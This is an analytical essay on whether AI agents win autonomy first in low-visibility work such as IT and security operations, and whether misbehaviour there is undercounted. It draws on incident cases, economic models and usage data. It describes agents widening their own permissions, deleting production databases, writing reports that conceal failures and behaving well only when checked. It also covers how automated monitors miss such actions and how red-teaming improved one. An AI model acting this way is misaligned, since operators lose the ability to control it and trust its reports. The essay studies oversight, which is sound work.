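# Do AI agents gain autonomy first where their misbehaviour is least visible?

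## The claim and what would test it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Companies use agents to answer customers, write programs, keep servers running and investigate possible cyberattacks. One forecast is that agents will first be allowed to act alone where few people are watching. The main examples are running computer infrastructure and handling security alerts. If so, an agent pursuing aims nobody gave it could go undetected for a long time, and public counts of AI incidents would be too low.

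For example, a shop might put an agent on its website to answer questions about refunds. Such chatbots sometimes invent an answer that sounds like company policy when they lack information, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers leaving businesses to pay for these errors. The customer has the wrong answer in writing, may lose money because of it and has good reason to complain.

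The same shop has another agent that adjusts its servers overnight. One night this agent shuts down some machines to save money and restarts a program that has hung. To restart it, the agent gives itself wider permissions than anyone meant it to have. The website works in the morning, so no one has a reason to open the file that records the change of permissions.

The shop is invented, but engineers do let agents change live systems. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let a coding agent named Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025. The agent's fix was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon rejects this account.

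### The forecast and the inference

The claim combines a forecast and an inference, either of which can be true without the other. The forecast is that agents will gain autonomy first where their misbehaviour is hard to see. The inference is that people will therefore find misaligned behaviour late or undercount it.

Even if the forecast is right and agents run servers with nobody watching, their misbehaviour may be noticed quickly. A second program might read every command and raise an alarm within a minute, or the misbehaviour might break something. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that an agent working for PocketOS, a rental management platform, misread a routine task and deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. No human could have stepped in, but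 the company and its customers learned of the error almost at once because it caused a 30-hour outage.

That case is less reassuring than it looks, because a deleted database is easy to notice and the inference is mostly about actions that leave the service running, like the widened permissions in the hypothetical shop.

Even if the forecast is wrong, and agents gain autonomy first in full view of staff and customers, people could still miss much of their misbehaviour. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical agent that screens résumés, holds interviews, makes the hiring decision and then assesses the people it hired. Recruiters and applicants meet it every day, but a bias in its choices might become apparent only to someone comparing many companies over several years. Misbehaviour would then be undercounted, but not because agents had started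 out in back-end work.

### Agent, autonomy, misbehaviour, misalignment

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, which is close to the definition given above. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent more narrowly, as pursuing its goals "with little to no human oversight". That definition would not suit the present question, because it assumes in advance how closely people watch the agent.

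Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing, approving or watching its steps. It depends on how a model is deployed, not only on the model itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's capability and working environment. The essay sets out five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level, observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision.

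A human in the loop is a person who approves or can correct an agent's actions while it works. Having one does not guarantee careful review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Such a user is nominally an approver, but in practice the agent may be close to the observer level, with an inattentive observer.

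Misbehaviour is any action an agent takes against what its user or operator intended, whatever the cause. One possible cause is misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developer or user did not intend. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They use "misalignment" only for cases where the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, in a broad sense of "knowingly", and call the rest "mistakes". Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes a blackout because it does not know the line needs maintenance. If the agent knew this and overloaded the line anyway, against its developer's intent, the blackout would be the same but the cause would be misalignment.

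Misalignment also comes in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but hardly dangerous. Finding that some deployed agents are misaligned would therefore not be alarming in itself, and the inference matters most for stronger forms of misalignment. Incident reports are a poor guide to those forms because they record misbehaviour, and establishing its cause often takes a separate investigation.

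### Three parts of visibility

Visibility is the chance that someone able to act on misbehaviour notices it. Chan and colleagues use the word more broadly to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, but they also stress that different parties see different things. The company that serves an agent to its users can in principle see everything that goes in and out, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests sent to that tool. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists collusion and contagion among agents as patterns that no single party can see. Any claim about visibility therefore has to specify who can see the misbehaviour, whether that is a user, an operator, a developer or the public.

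Misbehaviour can be visible to people watching live, to anyone who could read the records later, or to outsiders who feel the effects. Often it is visible in one of these ways but not another. Chan and colleagues compare live monitoring with the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately even though nobody keeps a copy of the chat. With agents, it is more common to have records without effective live monitoring. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can build agents that automatically write detailed records of what they do, which human workers seldom manage, but that agents act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring to work.

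IT operations is the clearest example. Its staff keep an organisation's computers, networks and cloud services running. They add capacity when traffic rises, install updates, restore lost data and respond to alarms at any hour. Ordinary software has long done some of this work. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions programs that adjust server capacity, move workloads and restart failed services. Those programs follow rules that an engineer wrote in advance, whereas an agent can work out its own remedy. In both cases, the machines log nearly everything, but hardly anyone reads the logs unless something has gone wrong.

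Security operations staff watch the same systems for attacks. They sort alerts, trace where a suspicious login came from, judge whether it belongs to an intruder and, if so, lock the account or cut the machine off from the network. According to an SC Media commentary, *Turn agentic AI from a risk to a decisive advantage*, agents can gather context and test hypotheses in seconds, work that used to take hours. When an agent does this monitoring and wrongly dismisses an alert, it removes the signal that would have prompted a person to investigate.

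| Deployment | People watching live | Records someone could read later | Outsiders who feel the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | The customer, for one conversation | Transcripts | Customers, often within days |
| Agent changing server settings overnight | Usually nobody | Detailed logs | Customers if the service fails, otherwise no one |
| Agent sorting security alerts | Analysts, for the alerts that reach them | Detailed logs | No one until an intruder does damage |
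| Hiring agent | Recruiters and applicants, one case at a time | Scores and interview records | Rejected applicants, who rarely learn the reason |

These are typical arrangements rather than measurements, and an organisation can change most of them by hiring a night shift or deleting its logs. Even the top row is less certain than it seems, because a customer can read an invented refund rule and not notice the misbehaviour when the rule sounds genuine.

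### Detection probability, lag and route

Detection probability is the share of misbehaviour that anyone notices. Suppose the agents in a data centre take 200 unwanted actions in a year and staff notice 20 of them, so the detection probability is 10%. A customer-service agent takes 25 unwanted actions and customers notice 20, so the detection probability is 80%. Both settings add 20 cases to the statistics, though the data centre had eight times as much misbehaviour.

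Detection lag is the time between misbehaviour and someone noticing it. Computer security has good figures on this for human intruders. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report based on the security firm Mandiant's own investigations, the median time an intruder stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes this largely to long-running intrusions, often by attackers who had settled in devices at the edge of a network. These devices typically lack standard telemetry, meaning automatic reports on their own activity. This illustrates, with people in place of agents, the inference that discovery takes longer where records are thin. The figure leaves out intrusions that no one has found yet, so the true typical lag is probably longer.

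A delay in discovery can lower the count even if every case is eventually found. If misbehaviour doubles each year and each case is discovered a year after it occurs, the number of cases discovered in any year will be half the number that occurred that year.

Detection route is how a case came to light, whether through a user, a victim, an automated monitor, an audit or chance. Fraud committed by employees most often comes to light through tips. Professional Security (2026) reports from a study by fraud examiners that 43% of cases surfaced after a tip, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. An agent changing server settings at night has no coworker nearby to notice and report it. If tips are as important for detecting agent misbehaviour as they are for detecting fraud, moving work to unattended agents removes one of the best detection routes, and automated monitors would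 have to make up the loss.

### Evidence for and against

The forecast would be supported if agents had more autonomy in low-visibility work than in high-visibility work when capability and stakes were equal. Anthropic scored the actions of agents built on its models from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while releasing bug fixes to live web applications averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. Few people watch a health check, but very little can go wrong in one, so the low stakes may entirely explain the autonomy. A fair comparison would measure how much autonomy the same model has when it issues a refund that a customer sees and when it makes a server change that no customer sees, with mistakes in either task causing similar harm.

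The forecast is also true by definition if researchers measure autonomy and visibility on the same deployment at the same time, because autonomy and low visibility both partly mean that nobody is watching. They can avoid this by measuring visibility before the agent is deployed, asking how many people saw this kind of work when employees or simple programs did it. They also need dates to test which agents gained autonomy first, because a snapshot in which server agents have more autonomy than customer-service agents does not show which group got it earlier.

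The forecast would be undermined if agents had the most autonomy where users see the results at once, if organisations restricted agents where they cannot monitor them, or if the difference in autonomy between visible and less visible work disappeared once stakes were equal. Programming, which accounts for much of today's agent use, is hard to classify as visible or less visible because the programmer is at the screen but may have stopped reading the agent's output.

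Comparing the incidents people had noticed with those a thorough search turns up would test the inference. It would look sound if auditors went through complete logs and found many serious incidents that no one had reported, with more of them in server rooms than in customer service, and weak if they found little that was new. A low number of reported incidents can't settle the question, because both good behaviour and poor detection produce it.

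The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remains limited for most risks, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of imperfect source. AI developers' usage records bear directly on the forecast because they show what agents do and how much a person takes part, but Anthropic warns that an agent that looks autonomous in its data may have human reviewers at a later stage whom the company cannot observe. Surveys can reach those reviewers and cover what an organisation permits or plans, but they rely on what respondents know and will admit.

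Testing the inference requires other evidence. Incident databases show how cases come to light, but they contain only what someone noticed, and usually what did harm. The OECD classes the PocketOS deletion as an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers, so a quietly widened permission would not qualify on the same grounds. Detailed investigations of single cases can establish the delay before discovery and sometimes the cause, but not how often such things happen. The whole course of failures in older automated systems is known, including any years before discovery, but the software involved had no aims that could be misaligned. In an experiment, researchers can plant a known number of bad actions and count how many the overseers catch, which measures detection probability directly, though in artificial conditions. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate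 the number of missed cases. One method is to compare two independent searches of the same activity. If both find mostly the same cases, few probably remain hidden, whereas little overlap suggests that many do.

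## Why agents might go first where few people watch, and why they might not

When a company lets an agent act alone, it saves the time of whoever would have done or approved the work. It weighs that saving against the mistakes it expects, which it estimates largely from the mistakes it has heard about. The hypothetical shop would hear about an invented refund rule from a customer, but nobody would tell it about the widened permissions. After a month of nights with no reported problems, the owner could easily conclude that the server agent was the more reliable of the two.

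Speed is another reason to let the server agent act without approval. If the agent needs two seconds to make a change and an engineer needs two minutes to approve it, the change takes about sixty times as long with approval, and at three in the morning the engineer also has to be woken.

Security operations may have too few staff as well. Suppose five analysts each spend ten minutes on an alert. They get through 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift, so if 2,000 arrive, 1,760 (88%) go unread. An agent that handles those alerts replaces nobody, and it can be wrong quite often and still be better than leaving them unread. A shop that left 88% of its customers unanswered would lose them and have to hire more people.

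### What a deployer pays for

A simple inequality combines these reasons. A deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an agent to work, delegates a task when

b > p·q·L + m

Here b is the benefit of delegating one task, q is the chance that the agent fails at it, L is the loss from a failure, m is the cost of monitoring the task and p is the chance that the deployer notices a failure. The true expected loss is q·L, but the deployer sees only p·q·L.

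A task with b = $10, q = 2%, L = $1,000 and m = 0 has a true expected loss of $20. A deployer that notices every failure (p = 1) sees the full $20 loss, which exceeds the $10 benefit, and keeps the task with people. One that notices three failures in ten (p = 0.3) sees a loss of only $6 and hands the task to the agent, though the true loss is still $20. With these numbers, a deployer hands over the task if it notices fewer than half of the failures (p < 0.5).

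Over 10,000 such tasks, the agent fails about 200 times and causes $200,000 of losses. The deployer notices only 60 of these failures, which cost $60,000. Since the benefit from delegating is $100,000, the deployer believes it has gained $40,000 when it has actually lost $100,000.

If the deployer bears the other $140,000 itself, perhaps through a break-in that nobody traces to the agent, it has made a mistake that better records could correct. But if customers or strangers bear it, the deployer has counted its own costs correctly, and better records might change nothing.

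*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a selfish reason to leave agents' work unchecked. In its model, deployers skip checks that cost more than they are willing to pay, and they are willing to pay less because much of the loss from a failure would fall on others. They pay for expert review where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but spend far less on checking where harm is spread across many people and enforcement is weak. This only partly supports the forecast that agents will gain autonomy first where few people watch, because an employer can bear the full loss when unwatched work fails. A retailer, for example, loses its own sales when its website goes down, even in the middle of the night.

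The inequality also implies that deployers have little incentive to monitor. Suppose a deployer could spend $1 per task on a system that raises p from 0.3 to 0.9 but does nothing to prevent or repair failures. The apparent cost would rise from $6 to $19, and the deployer would stop using the agent for the job. That would leave the deployer better off if it had been bearing the hidden losses, but a manager who judges the agent by its reported costs has little reason to buy the system. Monitoring that stops failures before they do damage is easier to sell, because it also reduces L.

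Autonomy could become more common in work that few people watch even if nobody did these calculations. Suppose many companies try agents in both customer service and server management, and each withdraws an agent at the first failure it notices. The agents fail at 2% of tasks in both jobs, but companies notice every failure in customer service and only three in ten in server management. After 100 tasks, about 13% of the customer service agents would still be running, compared with about 55% of the server management agents. A survey at that point would find more agents in server management, even though companies had introduced them in both jobs at the same time.

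Mistakes on live servers can cost far more than $1,000, which is the main difficulty for the forecast. With p at 0.3 and q at 2%, the apparent cost exceeds the $10 benefit once L passes about $1,667. An outage like the one at PocketOS would probably cost a business much more than that, and everyone would notice. A sensible deployer would therefore keep agents away from commands that can delete a database, while letting them adjust settings or dismiss alerts. The forecast is more plausible for these less visible actions than for infrastructure work as a whole.

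### Trust built on checked results

The opposing view is that deployers give an agent more autonomy as they check its work and find it sound. Agents would then gain autonomy first where their work is easy to check. Mochen Yang's *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) lists programming, mathematics and web search among the tasks that are easier to check than to do. A programmer can run the code, a proof assistant can check a proof, and anyone can click a link to see whether the page exists.

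Easy checks also help developers train better agents. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei is thinking of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best when people agree on what a good solution is, checks are quick and can run in large numbers, and the score closely tracks quality and can rank solutions. An agent for easily checked work would have a lower q, and its deployer would have better evidence of that.

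The history of AI products fits this view so far. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely adopted systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. People can also check an agent's work after it finishes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has their code ready for review by morning. Nobody watches those agents live, but their autonomy depends on someone being able to inspect their output.

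How much checking would justify leaving an agent alone? If each task fails independently with probability q, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% confident that q is below a given value, a deployer needs a clean run long enough that it would happen only 5% of the time at that value:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that q is under 1%, a deployer needs about 300 checked tasks with no failures. In the example above, the $10 benefit equals the true expected loss when the failure rate is 1%, so 300 clean checks would be enough to justify delegation.

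The cost of that evidence varies greatly. If automated tests reduce the cost of a check to 50 cents, 300 checks cost $150, which the deployer recovers after 15 tasks at a benefit of $10 each. If each check requires an engineer to spend an hour, at $100, reconstructing what the agent did, the same evidence costs $30,000 and takes 3,000 tasks to recover.

A deployer that checks one task in ten must let the agent complete 3,000 tasks to collect 300 checks. If one of those checks finds a failure, the number of checks needed rises to about 475. Catalini and colleagues expect such sampling to be unavoidable because companies can add agents much faster than they can train expert reviewers.

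The rule of three works only if the sample is random and q stays the same, so a new model version or a harder set of tasks means starting again. The agent must also behave the same way whether or not anyone checks. An agent that behaved well only on tasks it expected someone to inspect could pass however often it failed on the others.

### When results are hard to measure

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who can reward a worker for results and forbid activities that compete with the job. When results are hard to measure, the employer should reward them less and forbid more of those activities.

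The best commission rate in their model is

α = v / (1 + r·σ²/s)

where v is the value of the worker's effort to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure of performance and s is how strongly effort responds to pay. Set v, r and s to 1 and hold them there. With a perfect measure (σ² = 0), the worker receives the full value of the work. When σ² is 1 the share falls to a half, and when σ² is 4 it falls to a fifth. A worker with so little at stake will spend more time on other things, so the employer bans more of them. A salesperson on commission may be free to make personal calls that an office clerk on a fixed wage may not.

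Some evidence suggests that employers do this. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales best predicted whether a firm used its own sales staff or independent representatives. Firms were more likely to use their own staff when sales were hard to measure. One of their explanations is that firms can restrict employees more easily than independent representatives, for example by stopping them from selling other manufacturers' products.

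Only part of this theory applies to AI agents, because they earn no commission. But an employer can still restrict an agent whose results it cannot measure. The hypothetical shop could let its server agent read settings without changing them, or allow only a short list of changes. If deployers behave this way, agents will have less autonomy where their misbehaviour is hard to see, the opposite of the forecast.

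Some results of server work, however, are easier to check than others. Wei points out that engineers take years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check whether the site works. That check would miss the widened permissions. If the shop recorded 300 nights without an outage, it could use the rule of three to get good evidence about how rare outages are, but it would have no evidence about permissions.

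Holmstrom and Milgrom show why such a partial measure can be harmful. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. A home contractor rewarded for finishing on time may likewise work less carefully. An agent trained or selected mainly for keeping websites online could neglect security. One remedy in their paper is to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. The shop could let the agent restart programs while a person continues to grant permissions.

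In *What failure looks like*, Christiano extends the worry to society as a whole. He thinks machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this is likely enough to worry about, though its author considers none of the objections decisive. The forecast about agents needs only the much weaker claim that companies routinely measure whether a service is running and seldom measure what an agent did to keep it running.

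### Whether deployers treat silence as success

Both sides can accept the delegation inequality. They disagree about what a deployer concludes when it hears of no failures.

Suppose an agent fails at 2% of tasks and has completed 300. If the deployer notices every failure, the chance of a perfect record is about 0.2%, so a perfect record is strong evidence that the agent's failure rate is below 2%. If the deployer notices three failures in ten, the chance of a perfect record rises to 16%. If the deployer notices only one in twenty, it rises to 74%, and the deployer can learn almost nothing about the agent from a perfect record.

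A deployer that knows its own detection probability can correct for the failures it misses. If it notices 60 failures in 10,000 tasks and p = 0.3, it divides 60 by 0.3, estimates 200 failures and refuses to delegate the $10 task. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also knows how noisy its measure is. A deployer that assumes it has noticed every failure puts the failure rate at 0.6%. The forecast depends on deployers commonly making this mistake, or on their not caring about losses that fall on others.

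Even a careful company could make the mistake. It learns of noticed failures without looking for them, but it can't know p until it audits a random sample or plants errors to see how many staff find. Without p, it can't estimate its total failures from the ones it noticed. Usage data don't settle the question. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approve all its actions automatically more often than new users do, which could reflect either earned trust or habit.

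Catalini and colleagues combine the two views in a sequence. Agents first spread through work that people can check cheaply, and competition then pushes companies to use them where checking is expensive. In their model the cost of checking a task is

w·t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the true outcome becomes known and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds. The shop might learn about its widened permissions only when an intruder used them, months later. Experience lowers the cost, but if experts' wages rise faster than their experience, hiring better experts makes checking more expensive.

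Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". Catalini told MIT Sloan that unchecked work is like "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes" that will eventually come due. If this sequence is right, the forecast that agents gain autonomy first where misbehaviour is least visible is wrong, but misbehaviour could still be undercounted later. The second stage is so far a theoretical result that depends on automation getting cheaper faster than checking does, and better monitoring tools could make that assumption false.

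### Whether logs can replace people

A third view is that work with few people around may be easier to monitor than work in front of customers. An agent that manages servers acts by sending commands, and the system can record each one with the time and the account that sent it. A program can then check every command against the agent's permissions. Judging how an agent handled a refund request is harder, because the customer may have left out an important detail. On this view, moving agents to server work would make their misbehaviour more likely to be detected.

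Catalini and colleagues give this view some support. In their model, audit trails and better monitoring tools reveal failures sooner, which lowers the cost of checking. Logs that nobody can secretly alter would also make it cheaper to establish which model acted, which tools it used and who gave permission. Some tasks would then move from the risky zone to the one where companies can afford to check.

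Anthropic has tested an automated reader of this kind, which checks each action its coding agent proposes and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Anthropic reports that in a study with 1,053 paid testers, the automated reader blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The company was making the case for its own product, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Automated readers may do less well with actions that look routine.

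One case inside Anthropic closely resembles the shop's problem. A user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch, but it had the words "read-only" to compare with the agent's action. The shop's agent has a general instruction to keep the website running, so a reader would need another source for the limits on its permissions.

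A log therefore helps only if a person or program checks it for the right signs of misbehaviour and the findings are acted on. Suppose a company's logs capture 99% of an agent's actions and a program reads all of them. Its rules flag 40% of the logged misbehaviour, and staff follow up half of the alarms. The detection probability is 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 20%, despite an almost complete record. Adding more rules could produce more alarms than the staff can investigate, which is the problem that security teams wanted agents to solve.

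The records can be hard to use. Mitchell and colleagues describe them as long, dense and spread across software components that may change or disappear. They add that it can be practically impossible to find out why an agent chose a particular tool, and that agents sometimes write reports that conceal their failures. A reader who relied on those reports without checking the underlying commands could miss the most important failures.

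Using one AI system to read another's logs solves the shortage of readers, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the agent it checks is likely to have the same blind spots. Reported failures could then fall while real failures rose.

Outside testing can uncover some of those blind spots. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples of misbehaviour and shared some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the check more information about the systems it protects, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The check also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so the improvement was not limited to the shared examples. But it began with people looking for what the check missed. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

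An advantage of logs over live observation is that, if a company keeps them, investigators can search them a year later for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of at the time. That would raise the share of cases that people eventually find, but they would not find them any sooner.

The three views lead to different, testable predictions. If Catalini and colleagues are right about the sequence, early evidence should fit "trust follows checking" and later evidence should increasingly fit "silence counts as success".

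| What researchers could observe | Silence counts as success | Trust follows checking | Logs replace watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents first act alone | Back-end work whose failures stay quiet | Work with cheap and reliable checks, such as programming | Work that leaves structured logs, including server management |
| Response to months without complaints | Deployers extend autonomy | Deployers extend autonomy only if checked samples were clean | Deployers extend autonomy if automated readers found nothing |
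| Effect of better monitoring | Autonomy falls as hidden failures come to light | Autonomy rises if the results are good | Autonomy and the share of failures detected both rise |
| Response to results that are hard to measure | Deployers delegate anyway | Deployers restrict the agent's permissions | Deployers improve logging before they delegate |
| Result of a thorough audit | Many unreported failures, mostly where few people watch | Few surprises where agents act alone | Few surprises of the kinds that software looks for, perhaps many of other kinds |

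## Usage records: where agents act with least human involvement

When an agent calls an AI model over the internet, the model's developer can record the request. Anthropic and OpenAI both published analyses of such records in 2026. The analyses show agents working mostly on software, usually with some human involvement. Some of the most autonomous agents do routine background jobs in which little can go wrong. This only partly fits the forecast that agents gain autonomy first where their misbehaviour is least visible.

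### The work agents do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which customers' programs use its models. A tool call is one action by an agent through software, such as editing a file or querying a database. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call using its context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far.

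Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

Back-office work looks larger in figures that sort use by occupation. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, compared data from several providers and found that office and administrative tasks made up 15.1% of Anthropic's API use in November 2025, against 8.3% of its chatbot use. In an earlier report, Anthropic also found that 77% of business API use followed automation patterns, in which the user delegates a task instead of working through it with the model, compared with about half of chatbot use. The forecast would predict this combination, but so would the simpler explanation that companies choose the API when they already want to automate something.

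Stein's own study counted the tools available to agents. Many agents use outside software through MCP servers, small programs that follow the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools. Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of these servers. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were real servers with clearly described tools, and together they offered 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools by field of work and by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Fourteen experts labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model on 81% of the labels for what a tool does.

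Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools. Among the 3,854 servers for which Stein also had download figures, those mainly for software and IT received 90% of the downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together accounted for 18% of the tools and 5% of the server downloads. These categories are too broad to test the forecast, because IT includes building, running and securing computer systems, and another category includes both answering customers and bookkeeping.

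OpenAI's records separate some of these jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) sorts users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the kind of request each made most often. On organisational accounts, 11% of users mainly did the work of DevOps or site reliability engineers, who release software and keep it running. Another 2% worked on systems infrastructure and only 1% on security, perhaps because security staff prefer specialised products to a coding agent. The largest group, at 18%, was full-stack engineers, who build whole applications. A substantial share of Codex users at work therefore already use it mainly for IT operations. These figures don't measure how closely users watch the agent.

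Public instructions for agents give a similar ranking. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected 887,568 "skill" files, which tell an agent how to carry out a recurring task, and measured how closely their descriptions resemble the tasks in a US government database of occupations. Computer programmers ranked first and software testers second. Computer user support specialists, who deal with people, tied for fourth, and database administrators ranked ninth. Neither network administrators nor information security analysts reached the top 20.

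Lee and colleagues also compared their ranking with an index of how suitable each occupation's tasks are for reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.26 for a measure of how much Claude is already used for those tasks. Because reinforcement learning favours work that is easy to check, the match gives some support to the view that people trust agents with such work. But it could also mean that people build agents for work that agents can do, as Lee and colleagues argue. Nor does a skill file show that an agent acts without approval, since the person who wrote it may still approve every step.

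Software engineers were the first to build agents at scale, and they naturally tried them on their own work. This may also explain programming's lead, and it is unrelated to visibility or checking.

### The most autonomous actions

Claude also scored each call for autonomy and risk. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a score of 10 means it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the values in between, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging a single action. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

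The table lists some of the groups Anthropic published. The last column is a guess based on the kind of work and does not come from the data.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk | Who would probably notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated break-ins and credential theft | 8.3 | 3.3 | Testers, if the actions are part of a test |
| Hidden backdoors that leak access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 | Testers, if the actions are part of a test |
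| Automated system health checks | 8.0 | 1.1 | Operations staff, after a missed fault |
| Cryptocurrency trades | 7.7 | 2.2 | The account's owner |
| Meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 | The participants |
| Watching email for urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 | The operators, if a message goes missing |
| Fire emergencies and safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 | The people asking for help |
| Bug fixes for live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 | The application's users |
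| Retrieving patient records | 3.2 | 4.4 | The person who asked for them |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 | Laboratory staff |

The health checks support the forecast only weakly, because little can go wrong in them. The simulated thefts seem to fit better, since they combine security work with the highest autonomy in the table and more than minimal risk. But Anthropic believes many of its riskiest groups are evaluations. People who have an agent steal fake passwords in a test usually want to read what it did, so the work is probably more visible than it seems.

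Meeting reminders do not fit the idea that agents gain autonomy first where their misbehaviour is least visible. If an agent sends a reminder with the wrong time, several people will notice that day. Agents that sort customer service requests also scored above 6 for autonomy, although customers have good reason to complain when their requests go to the wrong department. High autonomy therefore also occurs in work that people see. Health checks, reminders and email monitoring can all start from a timer or an incoming message, without a person present.

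The table shows averages, so a group of 200 calls would look the same as one of 20,000, and readers can't tell how much of all unattended work takes place in infrastructure or security. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers. If only a handful of companies let agents change firewall rules by themselves, those agents would be missing from the table, however autonomous they were.

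Risk was mostly low across the groups, autonomy varied widely, and few groups scored high on both. That is reassuring about the harm agents could do in late 2025 and early 2026, when Anthropic collected the data. It is less informative about visibility, because Claude had to judge risk from the context of a single call, where granting a permission can look like routine maintenance.

### How often a person takes part

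According to Claude's classifications, 73% of the tool calls had a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In this sample, that is about 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement and about 8,000 apparently irreversible ones.

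The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring about quiet misbehaviour, because a reversible change stays in place until someone finds it. In the hypothetical shop, an engineer could undo the widened permissions within seconds, so that change would count among the other 99.2%.

The 73% figure is also probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. If one in ten of the calls that Claude marked as involving a person involved nobody, the true share would be about 66%. But customers' own reviewers, whom Anthropic can't see, could still discover misbehaviour afterwards.

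Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. It was apparent in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding an unknown security flaw.

Anthropic offers two explanations. One is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If an approval takes ten seconds, a task with five steps needs 50 seconds of someone's time, and a task with 500 steps needs about 83 minutes. The other is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Anthropic could not test the second explanation on its API because it cannot measure how long each user there has used an agent.

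Neither explanation depends on whether outsiders would see a mistake. A long programming job and a long server migration would both tire the person approving the steps. This suggests that human involvement could decline in every field as agents take on longer tasks. Tasks are already getting longer. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of individual Codex users in December 2025 gave the agent at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours. By May 2026 the figure was 25.6%.

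### Approving less, interrupting more

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but not on the API. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (the agent's work from a user's message until it stops), while more experienced people interrupted about 9%.

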